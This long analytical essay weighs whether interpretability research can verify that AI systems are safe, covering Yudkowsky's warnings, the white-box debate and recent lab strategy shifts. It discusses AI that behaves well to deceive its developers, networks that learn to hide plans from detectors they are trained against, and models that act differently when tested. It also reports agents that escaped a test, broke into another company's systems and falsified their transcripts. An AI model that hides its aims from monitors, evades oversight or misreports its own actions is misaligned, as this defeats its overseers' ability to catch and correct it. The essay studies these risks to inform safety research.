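1. Developers have to do their safety training on systems too weak to be dangerous, and hope that the results carry over to stronger ones.
2. Stronger systems have new options, and faults can appear in them that never appeared in the weak ones.
3. People cannot check a strong system's plans by reading them, because the plans rely on facts about the world that people do not know.
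4. Good behaviour is poor evidence, because a system that understands its situation can behave well in order to deceive.
5. That leaves the system's internals, and nobody has a general method for giving a network a particular inner property or verifying that it is there.

Someone who correctly identifies ten thousand features in a network has made progress on the fifth step but may still not know what the system's goal is.

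The argument relies on dangerous abilities arriving quickly. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter statement of the position, opens with the premise that general AI will vastly outperform people immediately or very soon after it exists. If abilities grow slowly instead, some failures might be serious enough to study and small enough to survive. Yudkowsky answers that many faults will appear late, including deliberately looking well behaved to fool the programmers. If that fault is about average in how early it appears, he reasons, then around half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after it, when observations of the system are already hard to trust. He offers this as a guess made in ignorance, and no measurement supports the figure.

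In the later, edited copy of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky asks for good reason to believe, before anyone runs an AGI, that it will leave survivors. He would accept one that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. People sometimes take the warnings as a demand for proof, but he explicitly says he is not asking for "provable" alignment or certainty. The verification standard is stricter than what he asks for.

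### Finding a bad plan and building a system without one

*The Story So Far* describes an obvious way interpretability could help: find the circuits responsible for dishonesty and other bad behaviour, then redesign them. Yudkowsky doubts that the second step follows from the first. He begins by claiming that people have "no idea" what is going on inside large networks. He writes that a graph of where one layer directs its attention doesn't help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"

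He then supposes that researchers can answer that question. They examine a medium-strength system and find that it is planning to kill everyone, so they know not to run it. They still don't know how to build a stronger system without such a plan, and their only training method is the one that produced this system. In his example, DeepMind refuses to run the system and Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world two years later.

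The example is as much about competition between companies as about interpretability. Clear evidence that an AI was planning mass murder might persuade governments to stop every company, and detection would then have saved lives even though nobody had fixed the AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless hardware and software progress both halted worldwide. But he and Soares have since campaigned for an international halt, and a convincing detection would be about the best evidence they could have for one. The argument that detection achieves little is therefore weaker now than when he made it.

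In most engineering, finding a fault is the first step in fixing it. Researchers who traced a murderous plan through a network might learn which part of the training had produced it. Yudkowsky claims only that finding such a plan does not by itself fix the network, which is correct but leaves open how much more work a fix would take. He worries that the researchers would then have to find out whether their fix works in a much stronger system, and by his account they would get one chance.

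Even without a repair, a developer could use a detector as a filter, throwing away every system it flags and running the first one that passes. How well this works depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose that training produces a system with a lethal hidden plan with probability $p$, and that the detector catches such a plan with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. Then

$$P(\text{lethal} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

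If a system has a 50 percent chance of being lethal before testing ($p = 0.5$) and the detector catches 90 percent of lethal plans ($d = 0.9$), a system that passes still has about a 9 percent chance of being lethal. With $p = 0.99$ and the same detector, that chance is about 91 percent. The detector would have to catch 99 percent of lethal plans to lower it to 50 percent, and about 99.95 percent to lower it to 5 percent.

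The numbers are only illustrative, but they explain why hardly any interpretability result satisfies Yudkowsky even though he would accept terrible odds. He thinks $p$ is close to 1 with present methods, so even a modest level of safety requires a nearly perfect detector. Someone who thinks training usually goes well could reasonably consider an imperfect detector a great help. Much of the disagreement is about $p$, which nobody can estimate by counting features. Developers would also have to measure $d$ on weaker systems than the one they cared about, which might make the figure misleadingly high.

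### Training against the detector

A developer who has spent a lot of money on a system may not want to discard it, and may be tempted to keep training it until the detector no longer flags it. Yudkowsky argues that this partly removes bad thoughts and partly selects for bad thoughts that are "harder to detect".

Suppose a probe detects a plan by measuring activity along one direction in a network, and the training program penalises that activity. The network can avoid the penalty either by losing the plan or by representing it in another direction, which the probe does not measure. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it does not favour losing the plan.

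Suppose that a hundred systems have a lethal plan and the detector catches ninety. If the developer discards those ninety, ten dangerous systems remain undetected. If the developer instead retrains the ninety until they pass, and sixty lose the plan while thirty hide it, forty dangerous systems remain undetected.

A dispute in 2026 concerned a milder version of the practice. Goodfire, an AI interpretability startup, had trained a model using rewards from probes. It argued that training could not rearrange the activity the probes measured, because they read a frozen copy of the original model rather than the version in training. *AI 177 Part 2 Wish You Were Here* accepts that this is better but calls it playing with fire. It argues that with enough optimisation the new model would learn to produce outputs that lead the frozen copy to fool the evaluator, but concedes that the experiment probably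 did not involve enough to cause a serious problem.

The mechanism is plausible, and researchers can measure how quickly it ruins a detector. Yudkowsky wrote that the training works "partially" in each direction, which leaves room for cases in which most of the effect is good. He would add that an experimenter can count the hidden plans only with another way to find them, and that researchers may not have one for a system smarter than its makers.

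### Too little, too late

The year before the list, Yudkowsky forecast that Olah's research on reading networks would achieve far too little, far too late. The forecast appears in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat from early September 2021 with invited guests, most of them anonymous. He thought that when a dangerous AGI arrived, researchers would be able to show an interesting pattern in the attention of one layer, but not to tell whether the AGI was plotting to kill them. He nonetheless considered Olah exceptional in the field for pursuing something that might lead anywhere important.

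"Too late" implies a deadline. A preface to the transcript quotes Soares, who put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85 percent. Soares argued that experts can point to specific technical hurdles when a technology is very far off, but that by then people could name only intangible barriers to AGI. The forecast was about whether people would gain the necessary understanding before the systems arrived, which is close to Wiener's worry in 1960.

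Some later evidence favours this view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could help directly and measure its progress. A leading team had thus stopped aiming at the kind of understanding that Yudkowsky expected to come too late. But it believed that less complete work could still be valuable, which he doubts. Amodei accepts that interpretability must mature by a deadline to matter, and he urges researchers to move fast. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how likely researchers are to meet that deadline.

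In 2023 Soares wrote that he still supported the research, though he wanted researchers to keep their findings private if publishing them would make AI significantly more capable.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe AI as "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights but not the mind it produces. The book compares engineers to biologists who can read a person's entire genome but can't tell from it how that person will think. It also argues that safety methods developed before an AI could kill everyone will have to work immediately once one can.

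The comparison with DNA allows for partial understanding. Biologists know what many genes do, and doctors use that knowledge, but nobody can tell from a genome whether a person would embezzle money. A list of features might likewise be useful but incomplete. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a genome affects thought only through years of growth and experience, whereas a network's weights and activations are the computation itself. Researchers can record all of it, change one part and run the network again.

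### Predicting an AI's thinking

After Cammarata reported in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models, some researchers were arguing by October 2026 that networks had been readable all along. Yudkowsky replied by asking instead for an understanding detailed enough to predict an AI's thinking as it departs from human thinking.

The second half of the request matters more than the first. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to keep patients well, but the AI has learned to minimize the number of recorded symptoms. On an ordinary day, a doctor who knew nothing about its internals could predict its decisions by imagining what a caring colleague would do. Those predictions would fail when falsifying a record became easier than treating a patient. Researchers who found a feature that was active whenever patients improved might label it "patient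 welfare", and the label would fit nearly every example they checked. They would pass Yudkowsky's test if they could say beforehand that this AI would falsify the records.

This is the predictive standard. Yudkowsky's request does not mention the guarantee that verification would require.

Predicting what plan a network will settle on is also much harder than the kind of prediction some recent results offer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls neurons "predictable", meaning that a short description of a neuron helps to forecast when it will fire. Such forecasts do test the description, but a person could forecast each of a thousand neurons fairly well and still be unable to predict the network's plan, which depends on how the neurons work together and on the cases where the descriptions are wrong.

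Requiring people to predict what an AI will do seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's 2022 list. He argued there that people cannot foresee all the options a powerful AI will consider, and that an AI whose actions they could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than they are. The requirement is compatible with his argument if people only have to predict the AI's aims and not its particular moves, as in his earlier example of Deep Blue. Someone could then know that the hospital AI would cheat without knowing how.

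If Yudkowsky is right about $p$ and about the first critical try, the prediction would also have to be almost as reliable as verification. A forecast that is right nine times in ten, though valuable in most fields, would not be enough. If he is wrong about either, a good forecast with a known error rate could be enough.

### The charge that the standard rose

This position can look like a retreat from the original warning. In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that users had "no idea" how a neural network makes its decisions. Researchers then gave people some idea, and by 2026 he was asking for enough understanding to predict alien thinking. Someone who had spent those years interpreting networks might reasonably suspect that no result would ever have satisfied him.

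The dates do not fit that story very well. The 2026 wording is new, but he had raised both of its concerns before most of the progress he was responding to. He was asking whether an AGI was plotting to kill people in 2021, before Anthropic's researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He also raised the concern about thinking that departs from human thinking in the 2022 list, where he wrote that the contents of a network are probably so alien that they would be hard to understand even if people could see past the numbers.

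The reply from Yudkowsky's side is that the purpose of his warnings never changed. In 2001 he wrote that safety must not depend on an AI having limited intelligence. In 2008 he wanted its goals to survive self-improvement, and in 2014 he and Bostrom wanted people to verify what a system was trying to do. In 2022 he raised the same concern more bluntly when he asked whether the AI was planning to kill people. A correct account of some of the network's parts would not have resolved any of these concerns.

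His demands have fallen in one respect. The self-improvement argument of 2010 implied that each change an AI made to itself should carry only a tiny risk. In 2022 he was willing to accept a nearly 50% chance of a billion deaths. He said this was because of how bad he thought the situation had become, and he did not claim that the lower standard was comfortable.

The charge is stronger against Yudkowsky's descriptions of what people know. "No idea" was too strong even in 2022, because researchers had already traced a few circuits in image networks. The sentence is defensible if it means that nobody could answer the question about plans. Amodei made a similar statement three years later, but he added that people have no idea "at a specific or precise level", which makes the claim much easier to defend. Yudkowsky's version has no such qualification, so readers can test it against any discovery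 at all. He encouraged that test with his prediction market on whether researchers would find anything in a language model that was unknown in 2006.

His view of small gains has also shifted. Arbital's *Effability principle* said in 2017 that each additional insight into an AI's deep structure makes success a little more likely. By 2022 he was writing that even knowing what happens inside a weaker AGI would just let people die "with more dignity". These views are compatible if the remaining gap is enormous, and the Arbital page had allowed that a missing basic idea might doom the whole effort. But a researcher who read the 2017 page would have expected him to give partial results more credit than he did in 2022.

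If the 2008 remark about opacity set no standard for reading a network, as the reply about purpose implies, then nobody raised that standard later, and the charge fails. But then the remark did not demand verification either. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly claim that they have always wanted assurance about what an AI is trying to do, but they cannot say that the early warnings told interpretability researchers how much of a network they would need to understand.

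## The view that the warnings called networks unreadable and were wrong

Some critics think the early warnings described neural networks wrongly, even if the warnings set no standard for reading a network. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 chapter that users have "no idea" how a network makes its decisions and that networks "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". These critics want to judge his words by what researchers have since found inside networks, whatever his larger purpose was.

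One reason to hold him to his words is that he based advice on them. The chapter listed opacity among its reasons not to build Friendly AI on existing techniques. Bayesian Investor quotes a post on a MIRI research forum that used the same reasoning, warning that skipping the theory will "put your confusion in boxes and hide the actual problem". The post's example was logical uncertainty, or how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A network might learn to do this well, but its makers would still not know how it is done.

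That objection is much weaker if people can work out how a network computes its answers after it has been trained, as researchers did with the network that learned modular addition. Understanding one toy network falls far short of recovering a theory of logical uncertainty, but it shows that the objection depends on a factual claim about networks, which evidence can weaken.

In 2025 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, wrote that the conventional wisdom "for decades" had mistakenly held that nobody could work out what the models were thinking. He did not single out the AI risk community. His word "impossible" is also a stronger claim than "not easily", the phrase in Yudkowsky's chapter, so his history counts against an opinion that the chapter did not express.

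### The white box argument

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, challenged the view that neural networks are black boxes in *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023). Later that year, Belrose and Quintin Pope developed the argument in *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1 percent.

Belrose calls neural networks "white boxes" because their developers can read and change every weight. Belrose contrasts this with the brain, where nobody can observe which of a person's 86 billion neurons are firing at a given moment. Scanners detect only coarse traces such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Parents therefore have to shape children from the outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and Belrose finds it striking how well this usually works.

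Training makes use of this access. Let $w$ be the list of all the weights and $L(w)$ the network's error on whatever criterion the developers choose. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient $\nabla L(w)$, which gives the effect on the error of a tiny change to each weight. Each step of training is then

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nobody can do anything like this to a brain.

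Belrose concludes that this kind of training is almost impossible to trick. If an AI is secretly planning to kill someone, training "will notice this and almost surely make it less likely". Belrose's reason is that training favours the simplest solution that performs well, and a secret murder plot doesn't help a network earn better ratings from people. Belrose and Pope later added that training can take apart the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it for something that improves performance.

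Belrose also cites the brain's innate reward system as a precedent. It adjusts neural circuits directly, using rules simple enough to fit in a genome, and reliably gives people parental instincts and empathy for their friends. Developers can use much more sophisticated reward signals.

### Being able to change a network without understanding it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (December 2023). He agreed that developers can view every weight and activation and can run gradient descent on the weights. But suppose a language model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, and someone asks why it didn't output "banana". Byrnes wrote that a satisfying answer "might take me decades of work". If an aeroplane tended to pitch left in thin air, its designers could probably explain why fairly soon, and the programmers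 who maintain the Linux operating system can often explain its behaviour in minutes. (One reader thought decades too pessimistic and expected a rigorous set of tools for such questions in less than ten years, provided that developers did not keep switching to new kinds of model.)

Byrnes asked everyone to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" because different fields define them differently. A critic in the discussion of Belrose's essay had already separated two ideas that people conflate when they use these terms: being able to adjust a system and being able to understand it. A black box can have knobs on the outside that change what it does. A simple thermostat with a broken dial cannot be adjusted, but anyone can understand it after a thirty-second explanation.

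Soares objected that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Pope answered that the white box argument was about control and had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability. It would hold even if the people doing the training had no idea how the system worked inside. Belrose, who interpreted networks professionally, called mechanistic interpretability "icing on the cake" and was pessimistic about the usefulness of tracing circuits. The white box argument is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's "no idea", though it implies that this ignorance doesn't matter much.

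So the safety argument needs networks to be easy to change, and it also needs a claim about what training will change. The gradient concerns only $L$, and $L$ measures only what happens in training. Suppose that some weights $v$ support a plan that affects the network's output only when there is a real opportunity to seize power, and that no such opportunity arises in training. A small change to $v$ then makes no difference to any output that the training program scores, so

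$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 0,$$

and gradient descent leaves the plan where it is.

This is an extreme case. In a real network the same weights usually serve many functions, so training might well disrupt the plan while improving something else. Belrose and Pope expect roughly this. But an AI that sought high ratings as a means to its own ends could also earn them, and training would then strengthen the abilities that serve the plan. The fact that people have access to the weights doesn't show which of these would happen.

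Developers could try to put the plan itself into $L$, since Belrose says that training can improve performance on any criterion they specify. But they would first need a way to measure whether a network is planning murder, and Yudkowsky complains that nobody has one. The white box argument then depends on some understanding of the network, and it also faces the problem of training against a detector.

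Byrnes also doubted that the argument would apply to AI that keeps learning as it works, as people do. A person can have a secret desire for years without the brain's reward system erasing it. The results of an experiment on such an AI may also no longer hold after it reads something new. Belrose replied that experimenters could let the AI learn in many different settings and observe the results, and that the argument requires only that developers adjust the AI's circuits directly.

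*Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a post from December 2023, says that a model is a black box to people but not to the training algorithm. It compares people's view of a network to watching an encrypted computation without the key. The comparison is too pessimistic, because good encryption reveals nothing to someone with only part of the key, whereas a probe or a sparse autoencoder recovers part of what a network represents.

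### The dispute over "no idea"

In an online discussion in 2023, one reader said that Yudkowsky's repeated claim of "no idea" was untrue and that he must know it. The reader argued that researchers had already published partial analyses of how networks work and ways of controlling them in some detail. If Yudkowsky thought this research unhelpful, the reader said, he should say so instead of talking as though it did not exist.

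Others defended the phrase. One person could not think of another technology that people had built and understood so little. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had publicly praised Olah's research, so he could hardly have meant that no such research existed. This defender proposed testing understanding by whether anyone could write by hand the algorithms that a large model has learned, and said that nobody alive could. People also still say that nobody knows how the brain works, even though neuroscience exists. Someone else guessed that Yudkowsky's real view was more nuanced and that he had simplified it to reach a wide audience.

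The handwriting test is too strict. Passing it would take something close to a complete specification of the network's computation, and people who fail it may still know quite a lot about the network. As a critic in the thread replied, someone can know a great deal about a video game, and even edit its saved files, without being able to make the game.

The critic also took the phrase as a sign that Yudkowsky does not respond to evidence, and concluded that people should discount his confidence about extinction. A defender answered that findings about weak systems should change Yudkowsky's mind only if he expects them to carry over to strong ones, which he doesn't. This is a reasonable defence of his forecast, but it doesn't support the sentence, because "no idea" is a claim about current networks.

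People who say "no idea" often soften it when asked what they mean. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy said "no idea", and when the host suggested that this was a bit of an exaggeration, Leahy agreed and changed it to "basically no idea". He meant that he could not say why a GPT model had given a particular answer, or go in and fix it. The December 2023 post also has "no idea" in its title, but according to its text, interpretability has produced some insights, though not anything like a full understanding.

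That post recommends the message for the public, on the grounds that most people assume somebody programmed everything ChatGPT can do and understands it. "No idea" is close enough to the truth to correct that belief. But one commenter noted that people often can't explain why a drug or a plant variety behaves as it does either, and that it would seem misleading to tell the public "we have no idea" how most drugs work. Another said that nobody can redirect a rocket's exhaust once it is burning, yet engineers can design the rocket so that the exhaust does what they want. In the same way, developers can shape a model through its training data. The rocket comparison, like the white box argument, is about control and doesn't dispute the description of networks as opaque.

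Some of the knowledge critics cite is about training in general rather than any particular network. *Deep neural networks are not opaque* disputes the word "opaque" in Yudkowsky's 2022 list by summarising a textbook on deep learning theory by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. A commenter on the December 2023 post cited a mathematical explanation for the old puzzle of why training rarely gets stuck at a bad solution. Many of the places where training could settle are the same solution with the weights rearranged, so they have the same error.

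This kind of theory cannot be used to determine whether a given language model lies. But Yudkowsky's 2013 concession about opaque vision modules depended on people understanding the learning algorithm, so by that standard a better theory of training has some value even when no one has interpreted the trained network.

A single verdict on whether networks are opaque may also be too coarse, because reducing one kind of opacity need not reduce another. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds, traces each to a single property of networks, and asks how far methods for explaining networks can reduce each.

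"No idea" is false if taken literally, but the defenders are right that nobody could explain most of what a large model did. Yudkowsky's argument would have been almost as strong if he had made that narrower claim.

### What "easily" commits anyone to

The phrase "cannot easily be rendered unopaque" is harder to refute, because it allows for success after years of specialist work. An international project took thirteen years to sequence the first human genome. A laboratory can now sequence one in about a day, but that doesn't mean the job was easy in 1990.

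Still, the number of years that passed after 2008 is a poor measure of the difficulty, because some of the delay reflects neglect. Hardly anyone was trying to read networks at first, and Amodei describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt it in a truly systematic way. Yudkowsky himself attributed the opacity to developers who had not been thinking about the long-term problems.

Whether the phrase was right also depends on how much of a network has to become readable. Andrew Ng had shown by 2013 that researchers could find out what a single unit responds to. If that is enough, the phrase was already doubtful within a few years. But nobody has made a whole large language model readable, if that is the standard. The chapter doesn't specify which standard applies, so each side can choose the one that supports its view.

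Help from AI complicates the matter further. Suppose a developer can have one model describe every neuron in another overnight. The task is then easy for that developer in the ordinary sense, as long division is easy for anyone with a calculator. But people have good independent reasons to trust a calculator. If nobody has checked the model that writes the descriptions, some of the opacity has moved to that model. Testing the descriptions against fresh examples will catch ordinary mistakes, but it is less reassuring if the model might be deceptive.

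By October 2026 some researchers were making the bolder claim that networks had been readable all along. If they are right, the obstacle in 2008 was people's tools, and Yudkowsky was wrong to attribute it to the networks. He would still have been right that a user at the time could not easily read a network. Muehlhauser had raised a similar possibility in 2013.

### The advice to avoid neural networks

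A warning that networks are hard to read supports avoiding them only if inventing transparent AI is easier. Belrose criticizes that alternative. Belrose writes that until OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. According to Belrose, MIRI led the theoretical work and has since admitted that it failed. If transparent AI was harder to invent than opaque AI was to read, Yudkowsky could have been right about "easily" and still have given researchers bad advice about what to work on.

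He answers that the failure of the safer route does not make the other route safe. Someone who can find no safe way to build a machine can decline to build it, and he now asks governments to require this of everyone. His answer is consistent, but it no longer relies on any claim that networks are unreadable. It relies on his requirement that people have good reason to expect a safe outcome.

Discoveries inside networks can help people meet that requirement, but they do not refute it, because they do not show that an AI could be safe without meeting it. The 2008 chapter's demand for a stable goal would be much easier to meet if someone could locate an AI's goal in its weights and find it again after each round of self-improvement. Finding detectors for snouts and fur would disprove the "no idea" claim without bringing anyone closer to locating an AI's goal.

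## The view that understanding counts by degree and against a deadline

Dario Amodei agrees that people understand little of what happens inside large AI models and thinks this ignorance is dangerous, but he does not name a level of understanding at which a system becomes safe. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of the models, which he says is "not an all-or-nothing matter". Each advance helps people diagnose more of a model's problems, and the more advances they make before very powerful AI arrives, the better the chance that things go well. Amodei added dates to two earlier ideas: Wiener's 1960 call for understanding to keep pace with performance, and the claim in Arbital's *Effability principle* that each insight helps a little.

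### How much each gain is worth

Better understanding can lower risk in every case and still make very little difference. In the earlier example, a developer runs the first system that a detector passes. The table shows the chance that this system is lethal, for three guesses about how often training produces lethal systems.

| Training produces a lethal system | No detector | Detector catches half | Detector catches 90 percent |
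|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 99% of the time | 99% | 98% | 91% |

Better detection reduces the risk in every row, but a detector that catches half of all lethal systems roughly halves the risk in the first row and barely changes it in the last. Amodei and Yudkowsky could therefore agree that understanding counts by degree and still disagree about whether the next few years of research will matter much.

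### The 2027 goal

In April 2025 Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped interpretability would eventually provide something like a brain scan, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Developers would scan a model, treat what they found and scan it again, as doctors do with patients. If treatment means training the model until it passes the scan, it runs into the problem of training against a detector.

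Amodei would have bet strongly on having such a scan within five to ten years, by 2030 to 2035. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, a scan that arrived in 2030 would be three years late. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before going further, but that would not close a three-year gap. So a lot depends on Anthropic's nearer goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

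Judging whether Anthropic has met this goal requires deciding what to count. A fair test would resemble a trial of a medical screening method. One team would plant faults in some models and leave others alone, and a second team would examine them all without knowing which were which. Anthropic had already run a small, similar exercise. If tools that read the models' internals flagged 16 of 20 faulty models and one of 20 sound ones, that would look like success, because they would have caught most of the faulty models with few false alarms.

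The result would be much weaker if the four missed models were the ones that deceive people, since Amodei named deception first among the things a scan should find. It would also be weaker if ordinary conversation with the models had exposed the same 16, because interpretability would then have added nothing. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise on their own in training. But nobody has a complete list of the natural faults in a real model, so nobody can tell whether a method has found "most" of them. A good score on planted faults is probably the closest available substitute.

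The goal is far below the verification standard but more demanding than partial insight.

The closest thing to a public test so far is a smaller goal that Anthropic set in February 2026 for 1 October. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company would aim for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" in its assessments of new models. It was moderately confident of succeeding, and highly confident about the parts of the goal that did not involve interpretability. One worry, a smaller version of Amodei's race, was that applying these techniques to a new model might take longer than the time before its release.

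Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests, included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic did not say in this account how many problems its tools had found that behavioural tests had missed. An outsider can conclude that the company uses interpretability routinely, but not that interpretability detects most problems, or even that the company met the smaller goal.

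The time left is short. "By 2027" could mean by the end of 2026 or at some point in 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) still called it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it no longer aimed mainly for complete reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed with the progress it and others had made. It had seen real successes, but these came from very incomplete understanding, and a near-complete account of a network still seemed far out of reach.

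Some of the obstacles they listed come from the models. When researchers switch off one component to learn what it does, other components may compensate. This self-repair makes the experiment hard to interpret. Models now also write long chains of reasoning, hold conversations over many turns and use outside tools, and an explanation of one pass through the network covers only a small part of this behaviour. Other obstacles come from the researchers' methods. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a network's activity with significant errors, and the team saw no sign that these errors would go away.

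The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thought it had measured the wrong thing. It had tracked how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the network's activity for a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant or how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

The team learned more by trying to use sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, building a dataset for it worked better. The team cut back its work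 on the technique, and doubted that it could have made that decision confidently from reconstruction scores.

The team's new measure of success has two parts. A "North Star" is a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. A proxy task is something researchers can try now and score objectively, such as suppressing that behaviour in one current model. The team considers a proxy task good if success would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the larger goal. They start with the simplest methods, including reading what the model writes, and develop more complicated ones only when those fail. In exploratory projects, researchers work for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that could validate their findings.

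The team admits that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", yet miss strategic deception entirely. The researchers propose to keep looking for such failures and to replace any proxy that stops tracking the real goal. This helps only with failures they can find on current models, which is much the same limit Yudkowsky sees in all testing.

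Neel Nanda, who leads the team, began a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with an example from Anthropic. During an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers weakened the model's awareness of being tested and exposed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. They did this without needing a deep understanding of the model, by shifting its activity along a direction obtained from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of investment.

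### Anthropic's turn to present uses

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed course, about a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) describes the old agenda as fully understanding a network by breaking it into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also kept some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

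DeepMind's team had emphasized disappointment, but Lindsey's reasons are mostly about new demand. One is that reading a model's written reasoning may stop being a dependable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking without writing it out, people who want to monitor it have to look at the activations.

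The other pressing reason is the need to explain why models have misbehaved. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led to its decision.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what an investigation without such tools can look like. AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. For *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger James Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report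 for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words. The main model was no longer available even for questioning.

A word search cannot prove that nobody examined the internals, and Henry claims only that the reports do not mention anyone doing so. The incident also supports a simpler precaution, since OpenAI concluded that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Still, the case fits Amodei's picture of a race, because the agents were capable enough to break into another company and their investigators had to rely largely on the agents' own account.

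Anthropic's retired goal for October 2026 had two criteria: how much of a network remained unexplained, and tests on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its new aims call for different measures of success. A team that monitors misbehaviour has to measure how much it catches that a reader of the transcripts would miss, and how often it raises a false alarm. Finding causes is harder to score. Investigators can suppress a feature that they say drove a bad decision and check whether the decision changes, but the result may be unclear because of self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for the suppressed feature.

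### The case for keeping the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in a personal capacity the same month that DeepMind's team gave it up. Gao first compared understanding a network to debugging software. A programmer who prints a few values from a faulty program learns a little from each run and may form a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows everything the program is doing, so the programmer may notice several false assumptions at once. Full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a scheming model acts exactly like an honest one.

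Gao's second argument is that advanced AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. For example, the direction that exposed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked, but researchers got it from one pair of prompts, which gives them no theory of when it will fail. The pragmatic answer is to try the method again on each new model, which is reasonable as long as a failure is visible and survivable.

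One critic replied by asking what "full understanding" could mean. If it means that some person can answer any question about the model, it is unattainable, because models absorb more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. In a more modest version, the person can take a long time over each question and take in only the relevant detail. But to be certain of the answer, they must still rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn it, which again requires knowing everything. (The list of features with one entry missing had the same weakness.) The most modest version requires only answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The critic thought self-repair made even this hard, and saw little reason to still call it ambitious.

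This is a strong objection to treating full understanding as the endpoint, but a weaker one to Gao's reasons for working toward it, many of which the critic accepted. The critic wanted ambitious work to continue alongside other approaches, partly because it seemed more likely to carry over to very different systems, and suspected that the two sides might not disagree much about what to do. DeepMind's team also calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not want it to stop, but wants people to judge it by what it achieves on tasks. Here a disagreement remains, because if the main benefit of deep understanding is that it carries over to future systems, judging it by tasks on current models may undervalue it.

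The evidence on whether deeper understanding carries over is mixed. DeepMind's failed prediction about probes counts against assuming that a readable method is also robust. Huang and colleagues' successful forecasts from causal features are closer to what Gao would expect.

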